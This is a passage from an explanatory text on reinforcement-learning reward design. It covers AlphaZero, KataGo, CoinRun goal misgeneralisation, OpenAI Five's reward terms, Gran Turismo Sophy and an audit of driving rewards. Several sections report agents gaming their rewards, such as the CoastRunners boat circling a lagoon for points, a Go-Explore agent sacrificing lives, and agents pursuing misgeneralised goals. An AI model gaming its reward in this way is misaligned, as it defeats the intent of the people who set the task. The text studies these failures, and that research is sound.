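2. A tree search looks ahead from the position by simulating many continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to high values, and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
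3. The program picks its move using **π** and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and **p** closer to **π**. The updated network plays the next games.

The training step reduces a single quantity, the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

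The last term only keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The first term trains the network to predict results. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games from a certain kind of position and loses the other 40%. The average squared error is then 0.6(1 − v)² + 0.4(−1 − v)², which is lowest at v = 0.2, the expected result. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the next one, but AlphaZero compares its estimate for every position in the game directly with z, which is the same for a win on move 200 as for a win on move 30.

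The middle term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so if the search spends 80% of its attempts on a move the network had rated at 30%, training raises the network's probability for that move. The game's result affects the choice of moves only indirectly, through the values that guide the search.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. Silver and colleagues measured how long each network took to overtake an established program, then played 100-game matches with the fully trained versions at one minute per move.

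| Game | Time to overtake an established program | Match opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs, and their developers had used a great deal of expert knowledge to write and tune their evaluation rules. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for only three days, far less than the final version.

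AlphaZero's reward gave no credit for capturing pieces or protecting the king. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts like these inside the network. They trained simple linear models, called *probes*, to predict the concepts from the network's internal activity at many stages of training. Many concepts were easier to predict from this activity than from the raw board, so the network was computing something related to them.

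McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce the network's values from sets of human concepts. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has left) explained most of the value. King safety and mobility became important only much later. TD-Gammon had learned in a similar order, starting with fixed rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" and later learning how the worth of a position depends on the rest of the board. A designer who rewards captured pieces is hand-coding a rule that AlphaZero learned early, without the exceptions it learned later.

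The concepts emerged similarly in a second training run, but the program did not repeat the history of human chess. The probes show only a correlation, so they cannot show that AlphaZero chose its moves because of king safety.

### Why one number per game was enough

A chess game may contain a hundred decisions, but its result (a win, loss or draw) carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. Several features of board games make up for how little information the result gives about each decision.

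Most importantly, the reward is correct. A program cannot raise its return while lowering the true return, as defined in the previous section, because the two are the same. Further training therefore cannot do this kind of harm, so DeepMind could train its programs as much as it could afford.

Self-play also supplies opponents of the right strength. A beginner who always plays a world champion always loses. The value function soon predicts a loss from every position, and the results no longer show which moves were better. For a reward of +1 or −1, the variance of the result is 4q(1 − q), where q is the chance of winning. It is 1 when the players are equal and about 0.04 when the weaker one wins one game in a hundred. Against a copy of itself, an agent stays near the first figure however strong it becomes. (A car in traffic cannot count on this, because the drivers around it are not copies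 of the agent.)

Games are easy to generate. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The simulator was also perfect, because it only had to implement the rules of chess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning's successes still depend on accurate simulators. Tesauro made a similar point in 1995 when he contrasted games with financial markets, where the amount of past data is fixed.

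Finally, the search and the value function turn one result into guidance for every move. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions and score them exactly. Its choices there improve the network, which makes the values more accurate a few moves earlier, and this improvement gradually spreads back towards the opening. Once training is well under way, the network gets a detailed target, **π**, for each position, even though the rules give only one number per game.

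### What a reward for winning leaves open

AlphaGo Zero's value function estimated the probability of winning. In Go, the player with more points wins, but the size of the lead did not affect the program's reward. When the program was ahead, choosing an ambitious move over a safe one to win by more points therefore earned no extra reward.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin of the win or loss | Expected result | Expected lead |
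|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 0.5 points | 0.98 | 0.49 points |
| Ambitious | 90% | 20.5 points | 0.80 | 16.4 points |

An agent trained on the final result will play a move that gives up 20 points if it reduces the risk of losing from 10% to 1%. An agent trained on the size of its lead will play the riskier move instead. If both moves won 99% of the time, the agent trained on the result would have no reason to prefer either, and small errors in its estimates would determine which one it played.

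Go players noticed that when AlphaGo was ahead, it often played slack endgame moves that gave away points a professional would have taken. Some of these moves made the win safer and others made no difference to the chance of winning, but an observer cannot easily tell which are which. Rewarding only the result also encourages an agent that is behind to play wildly, because losing by 50 points gets the same reward as losing by half a point.

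In chess, if the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. If a tournament gave three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, a reward that matched this scoring would make a draw worth less than that gamble, and a program trained on it should take more risks.

Ignoring the margin of victory is harmless if only winning matters, but it is inconvenient for people who use these programs to study or to play with a handicap. David Wu gave these uses as his reasons for adding a score term to KataGo, an open-source Go program he introduced in a 2019 paper. KataGo's search maximises the value of winning plus a smaller value for the final score. The score term is steepest around the program's current score estimate and flattens on either side, so a huge lead is worth little more than a large one.

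The flattening matters. If a designer simply added a fixed bonus for each point of the lead, anything above about 0.011 per point would make the ambitious move in the table look better. Now suppose that the bonus levels off, so that a 20-point win adds 0.1, a 20-point loss subtracts 0.1, and half a point makes almost no difference. The ambitious move rises from 0.80 to 0.88, still well below 0.98. When two moves are equally safe, the bonus favours the one that wins by more. (These bonuses are invented and are not KataGo's settings.)

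Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method, would shuffle its pieces in completely won positions instead of finishing the game. In such positions, nearly every sensible move keeps the win, so the values of the moves are almost identical. Its developers added another output to the network, which predicts how many moves remain. The search then gives a small bonus to moves that shorten a won game or prolong a lost one. The developers capped this bonus and applied it only when the evaluation is already decisive.

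Wu changed what his program maximises, while the Leela developers kept the result as the measure of success and used the length of the game only to choose between nearly equal moves. Their solution resembles the priority order with a tolerance described in the previous section. A discount factor below 1 would also have encouraged quicker wins, but the program would then sometimes have chosen a faster win over a more certain one.

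### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A chess program plays its matches under the same rules as its training games. In the platform game CoinRun, conditions changed after training, and agents ran past a coin that was not in its usual place. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with varied obstacles, so the agents had to learn general skills. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agents still collected it fairly often, because it was often in their path. Interpreting such results requires knowing how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident.

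Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and compared the trained agent with a crude program that chose at random between running right and jumping right. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% and the program in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits could account for the entire difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

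The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. But the agents that ran on through a permeable end wall seem to have learned simply to keep moving right.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agents collected every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a good strategy in training, and the agents could do it more often than they could open chests.

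The reward function was correct in all of these games, so the remedy has to come from the training situations or the algorithm. Tasks differ greatly in how much variety the training situations need. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of CoinRun levels could find coins anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

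Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of that best, it may well stop at this agent. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

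They propose training on the levels where the agent has the highest *regret*, the gap between its return and the best return possible on that level. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version prevents this failure if the reward is also correct on the unusual levels. In their experiments, the strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. But it needed the exact best possible return, which can rarely be calculated outside small mazes. In the game with keys and chests, the same method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training.

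Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method derived two candidate reward functions from the training data and from unrewarded experience in the new levels. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, owns the method, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

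In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether the goals that agents learn by accident follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents had one target throughout, and others switched to a second target halfway. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

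Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more to an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns apparently depends on details of the images and the network that the reward does not control.

The order of training mattered as well. Brown and Young found that after the switch, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of their first target, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned less about the second target's new features. Two agents trained on the same two rewards in different orders can therefore end up with different goals.

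### Tasks without an agreed result

A program can check the final result of a chess game, and everyone accepts that result. Few tasks outside games are like this. A car that reaches its destination may have frightened a cyclist on the way, and people disagree about how much that should count. AlphaZero's reward was also its true objective, so its success doesn't show how safely one can optimise a reward that only approximates what people want.

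Mistakes in these games also do no harm. TD-Gammon could lose thousands of games while it learned not to leave its checkers exposed, but no one would let a car learn about crashes that way on a public road. Mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers are closer to board games, and developers now train language models on them.

These programs also don't show that rewarding only the final result works better than rewarding intermediate steps as well. Tesauro compared learning from self-play with learning from expert games, and DeepMind compared AlphaZero with programs built on human knowledge. Neither trained the same agent once on the result alone and once with added rewards.

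## Games in which designers rewarded intermediate steps

### When random play never reaches a reward

Two backgammon programs that move at random still finish their game eventually, and one of them wins, so even their first games contain some information about good play. In other tasks, random play almost never succeeds. If the agent is rewarded only for success, it sees only rewards of 0, which its value function already predicts, so it has no errors to learn from.

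Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores 24 rooms, became the standard example of a game whose rewards are hard to reach by chance. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a golden key. Even an agent with a 50% chance of choosing each action correctly would choose 50 correct actions in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, explored by sometimes choosing actions at random. In results from 2015, it scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

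One remedy is to reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A common *exploration bonus* is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of that, so the bonus fades and the game's own score increasingly guides the agent. Screens in a video game rarely repeat exactly, so the program has to estimate how familiar each new one is. Marc Bellemare and colleagues added such a bonus to DQN in 2016, and the agent reached far more of the pyramid's rooms.

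*Go-Explore* (2019) changed the search instead. Its algorithm records the situations it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to reach that situation again by luck. A second phase uses the best runs as demonstrations to train a policy that works despite the randomness of the normal game. The mean score was 43,763, or 666,474 when the researchers gave the algorithm some simple knowledge about the game. The best run passed 18 million, while the human record was 1.2 million. The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores high enough to trigger a bug that makes the game's score counter roll over.

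The game's score did not penalize losing a life, and one version of the agent in *First return, then explore* learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and another bug then kept it from moving on to the next level. The researchers solved the problem by ending each training episode at the first death.

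### OpenAI Five's list of rewards

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, mostly by having it play against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. The program makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

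Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they wanted the program to win but trained it with rewards and penalties for a longer list of events that players generally consider good or bad. They wrote the list at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and changed it only slightly afterward. These are some of its main terms.

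| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 | That hero |
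| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

The reward for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience. Those rewards together were too high, so the designers subtracted 0.6. Readers can't work out the agent's incentives from that row alone.

The weights also changed during a match. Heroes become so powerful that the last stages would otherwise produce most of the reward, so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Destroying a barracks earns more reward than winning at the start of a match, but after half an hour it earns about 1.3, roughly a quarter of the reward for a win.

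Discounting made the final result matter even less early in a game. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent started with a discount factor of 0.9993 per step, which reduces a win half an hour away to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. During the opening, such an agent learns almost entirely from gold, experience and other rewards that come soon. Berner and colleagues found that this agent won more often after further training with a discount factor closer to 1.

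The designers also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, because anything that helps one team in this game hurts the other. If every hero on both sides gains 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero. Without the subtraction, two copies of the agent could both have earned high rewards by gathering gold without fighting and delaying the end of the match.

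A further setting, *team spirit*, determined how far the heroes on a team shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, from 0 to 1. Say one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. With τ = 0.5, it receives 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and with τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, since a match has no individual winners. But sharing makes it harder to tell whose action earned the reward. In tests of early training, beginners improved fastest with τ = 0, and moderately skilled agents improved fastest with τ = 0.5.

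Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that the method's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The health term comes close to potential-based shaping, because a hero that loses health and then recovers it has roughly the same total reward as before, but the gold term does not, because a hero keeps the reward for gold that it later loses.

### A comparison with winning alone

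In a smaller Dota training run, which had no counterpart in the board-game programs, Berner and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards and trained an agent only on the result of each match. They also set the discount factor much closer to 1, so that a result up to an hour away would still count.

They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player scored 0 and a lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of matches. The agent reached 155. A program with hand-written rules, which could beat beginners but not regular amateurs, scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that defeated the world champions scored 254. The agent needed much more play than one trained on the full list to reach the same level. It played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of a match, as one would expect if learning spreads backwards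 from the result.

The researchers call this outcome surprising, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the extra rewards as important for successful training. These statements can both be true because the agent could learn without the extra rewards but learned much faster with them. Even a match between two equally bad teams produces a winner, so the agent had something to learn from, unlike DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. The faster learning matters when training takes ten months. It is unknown whether an agent trained only on wins would eventually have matched OpenAI Five, because the experiment covered only the early part of training.

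### CoastRunners and the score that came with the game

OpenAI's Dota team wrote its own reward. In the earlier circling-boat experiment described in the first section, OpenAI used the score built into the racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, part of an internal racing benchmark. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and travelled the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores.

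OpenAI's researchers used the score as their measure of success, and finishing did not count toward it. DeepMind later called the points a shaping reward, although the OpenAI researchers had not added them to help the agent learn to finish.

Circling earned a high score because the targets reappeared. In an invented example, the whole course takes two minutes and has 30 targets, each worth one point. A boat that circles the lagoon every ten seconds and hits three targets each time collects 36 points in the same two minutes. According to OpenAI, no normal run of the real course could have scored as much as the agent did, so circling was not a low-scoring strategy that more training would have corrected.

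The post suggests having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people judge some of its runs. If the reward had measured progress along the course and subtracted lost ground, circling would also have earned the agent nothing.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI used a progress reward of this kind for Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Sophy is a useful case between games and driving because the game simulates the physics of real cars closely and racing drivers have to respect rules of sportsmanship that nobody has written down precisely. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the following terms, with weights tuned by hand for each track.

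| Term | How it works |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while the car is off the course |
| Leaving the course | A penalty that grows with time off the course and with speed |
| Touching a wall | A penalty that grows with time in contact and with speed |
| Sliding tyres | A penalty for slip, which makes the car hard to control |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative if the opponent gains |
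| Any collision | A fixed penalty, whoever is to blame |
| Running into the car ahead | A penalty that grows with the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed penalty, used only on the fastest track, Sarthe |

A reward for progress gives the agent something to learn from as soon as it moves forward. An agent trained with a constant penalty for each step, the classic way to encourage speed, did not learn to complete the track, according to a passage from an early draft quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File*. With the progress reward and the penalties, Sophy took a few hours to learn to get round the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of human players in the comparison data.

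Removing the penalty for leaving the course even made the agent slower. On one track, its average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%. The penalty therefore worked partly as a shaping reward.

When Sophy was rewarded for progress but not for passing, it learned to follow a fast opponent, because it could collect a large reward without risking a collision. The researchers added the passing term to make overtaking worthwhile. They made it symmetrical so that an agent could not gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car.

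Collisions were much harder to handle. In competitive racing, officials called stewards consider the circumstances when deciding whether to penalise a driver, and they accept some accidental contact. The game recorded only that contact had occurred. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but as they made these rules more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive. The final version penalised every collision and added a further penalty for those that were probably unacceptable. When the researchers removed parts of these penalties, Sophy again became notably more aggressive.

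Raising the collision penalty too far caused the opposite problem. The agent avoided passing and gave up its racing line to get out of other cars' way. The designers had to find a range of weights that made the agent neither too aggressive nor too timid, and that range depended on the track. On Sarthe, where cars can exceed 300 km/h, the agent drove very timidly when the penalty for all collisions was larger, so the team added the separate term for unsporting collisions.

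With the same reward, Sophy could also learn to drive differently depending on its training opponents. It became too aggressive when it practised only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it practised against an aggressive opponent. Practising against copies of itself also prepared it poorly for humans, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would before a difficult corner. An agent that has never encountered this early braking will run into the car ahead. The researchers therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of opponents.

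In July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced as a team against four of the best Japanese players and lost by 86 points to 70. They won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers say that the July version was timid around other cars and at one point slowed down and moved over to let a rival pass. They say it also started races poorly and failed to use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

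Before October, the team adjusted the training situations to address these weaknesses, enlarged the network, improved the mixture of opponents and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. Because the team made so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much the changes to the rewards contributed. The October agent still received two penalties for excessive contact on Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

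Some of Sophy's remaining weaknesses were consistent with its discount factor. It acted ten times a second with γ = 0.9896, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for only about 4% of its value. The October agent still took the first chance to pass on a straight, even if this left the opponent room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that would soon have to slow down for a penalty, when a patient driver could have waited. J. Christian Gerdes, a reviewer who works on automated race cars, had argued that the July version's passing reward covered too short a time for the agent to learn such patience.

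The agent interface the researchers used was not available in commercial copies of the game. Polyphony Digital, which makes the series, released a version of Sophy to Gran Turismo 7 players in 2023.

### Would ordinary testing catch these faults?

Some evidence supports the view that these failures came from careless design and that any serious testing would expose them. OpenAI's Dota team knew the game well, and its first choice of rewards worked fairly well for the whole project. The agent that sacrificed its lives needed only a new rule for ending episodes, and the one that followed its rivals needed one more reward term. All of this happened in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody.

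A test reveals a fault in the reward only if it measures something other than that reward. OpenAI's racing benchmark recorded the CoastRunners score, and the circling agent did better than people by that measure. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the problem.

In Dota, the researchers could also check the win rate, which their rewards only approximated. While investigating another problem, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its matches against the old one. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the change barely affected the intermediate rewards.

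Watching the agents also helped, but it did not always lead to the right fix. At one stage, all five heroes crowded into one of the map's three lanes and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent outside its lane. A hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane at the start of a match lost nearly 9 points, more than the reward for winning. A later experiment showed that the lane assignments had brought little benefit.

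Sophy needed the most human attention because no program could reliably score its sportsmanship. The researchers saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time spent off the course. A committee then reviewed the remaining candidates' results and videos, raced the best against each other, and asked test drivers for their impressions. When a reviewer objected that human expertise had guided almost every part of the project, the researchers replied that this was unavoidable because sportsmanship has no precise definition.

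Such checking was slow because the game ran only in real time, and each experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. Trying a different collision weight could take more than a week, and the result still had to satisfy the test drivers. For the chaotic start at Sarthe, the team tried many versions of the reward and finally used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver at the first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

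The July agent had also gone through several stages of selection before it raced in public, but it was still timid. Published examples probably make testing look more effective than it is, because a fault that nobody noticed does not appear in a paper.

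## What published driving rewards ask for

Anyone who has the formula for a reward function can check it without training an agent by imagining two drives, adding up the points for each, and seeing whether the better drive earns more. Knox and colleagues did this for research on autonomous driving in an audit they released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers, 13 from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from venues more focused on driving, and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the authors for missing information, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end an episode.

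### Eight checks and their results

The audit applied eight checks. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first five as a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did |
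| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of the 9 rewards they could test |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more crashes than people accept | All 9 |
| Loopholes | The agent learns a bad habit that earns points | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing objectives | An outcome that matters earns or costs nothing | All 10 |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
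| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking. These habits often go with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. The loophole in the table also came from a shaping term, which rewarded a racing car for keeping to the middle of the track, so the car did not take the fastest line.

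Genuine objectives can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that, with correct weights, any such trade-off makes the drive better overall, because avoiding the collision is worth far more than the fuel. But an agent that gives up a genuine objective to earn shaping points can make the drive worse.

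Only three of these eight papers report the return their agents earned. If a paper reports frequent collisions but no return, readers cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward made collisions worthwhile.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. One of the ten rewards came from a task in which collisions seemed impossible, so they tested the other nine. These are the returns, mostly rounded.

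| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Complete drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, standard CARLA reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, following turn commands | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| City driving, with traffic lights | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
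| Crossing a junction | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper prints −515.71. Its own formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that reproduces its later results.)

Only the last two rewards score the crash lower than staying parked. In the others, the points for progress outweigh the crash penalty. The reward in the first row came with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns one point per metre, and the damage from a total wreck subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by driving 0.02 millimetres. In the second row, the car earned points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, it earned back the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian in less than a fifth of a second.

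These figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, which the papers often left out. Knox and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, although most of the teams trained with 0.99. Discounting would make the penalty for many of these crashes count even less, because it comes after the points for progress. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox treats discounting as a separate source of misalignment.

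A complete drive earns more than a crash in every row, so the comparison does not show that an agent trained on one of these rewards will try to crash. Under the CARLA reward, an agent that crashes halfway loses about 500 points of further progress, which is a good reason to avoid crashing. But this deterrent shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and an agent that crashes in the last few metres loses almost no reward.

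### How much risk each reward accepts

The two rewards that passed this test still had to pass the next one, which asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose a policy completes a drive with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(complete) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(complete) − G(crash)]

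For the junction, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. The car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash, which here is about five. Each crash also adds half a drive, so the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of the route

A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is one crash per 0.11 km. For the crowd, a drive is 40 metres long and the indifference point is one crash per 1.02 km.

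Part of this tolerance comes from settings outside the reward formula. The parked car at the junction loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second until the 20-second time limit. In a harder version of the task, with obstructed views, the limit was 60 seconds. If nothing else changes, a car that waits the full time then loses 3 points instead of 1, and crossing scores about as well as waiting even with one crash for every two successful crossings. A paper that omits the time limit therefore leaves out part of the objective.

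Knox and colleagues compared these results with the police-reported crash rates of US drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most crashes per kilometre of any age group. To estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age, the researchers multiplied this rate by 37, a published figure for the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving through a crowd, allows a crash rate 2,000 times this estimate.

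One crash in every six junction crossings would be unacceptable by any standard, though the comparison is harsh in some ways. The racing game was never meant to meet road-safety standards, and a kilometre made up entirely of junctions or crowds is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

A simpler reward makes the necessary penalty easy to calculate. Let the car earn one point per kilometre, let a parked car earn 0, and let a crash at mid-route cost C points. On a route of L kilometres, a complete drive earns L and a drive that ends in a crash earns L/2 − C. At the indifference point,

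0 = pL + (1 − p)(L/2 − C)

so p/(1 − p) = C/L − ½. Substituting this into the formula for distance gives

(C/L − ½ + ½) × L = C

The total reward is zero at one crash per C kilometres, whatever the length of the route. With a 10 km route and a penalty of 100, for example, a complete drive scores 10 and a drive that crashes halfway scores −95. It takes 9.5 complete drives to offset one crash, and those drives plus the half-drive before the crash add up to 100 km.

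If US drivers average 829,000 km per police-reported crash, a reward that rates driving above parking only when the car is at least that safe needs a crash penalty of about 829,000 points. The average varies by year and leaves out unreported crashes, but the penalty changes in proportion to it. The audit's estimates imply a penalty of roughly 75,000 points if the car must be only as safe as a sober 16- or 17-year-old driver, and roughly 2,000 if it must be only as safe as a drunk one.

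The required penalty also depends on how the designer counts progress. At one point per metre, it would have to be 829 million. The city-driving reward adds the car's speed ten times a second, so a kilometre earns 36,000 points and the penalty would have to be about 30 billion, but the published figure was 100.

An indifference point is only a minimum standard. A car that has passed it still gains from avoiding more crashes, and how many more it avoids depends on how much time and progress it would lose by driving more safely, as in the earlier speed model.

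### Would the car ever move?

The usual argument against such penalties is that they teach the agent to stay parked. In the simple reward above, a car that drives D kilometres per crash earns 1 − C/D points per kilometre, so driving is worthwhile only when D is greater than C. An agent that crashes every 2 km early in training would lose more than 400,000 points per kilometre with the full penalty. It would soon learn to stand still and then learn nothing more about driving. The worry is reasonable, since some simulated cars have learned to wait at green lights.

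Knox and colleagues reply that a small fixed penalty does not solve the problem, because the right penalty depends on how well the agent already drives. They suggest setting the true reward to reflect the level of safety people want and treating any leniency as temporary shaping. The penalty starts low and rises to its true value as the agent improves. With a penalty of 1, the beginner earns half a point per kilometre, so it gains by continuing to drive. Once it can drive 200 km between crashes, it earns the same half point per kilometre with a penalty of 100. Because the leniency is gone by the end of training, it does not change which policy is best. Training could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

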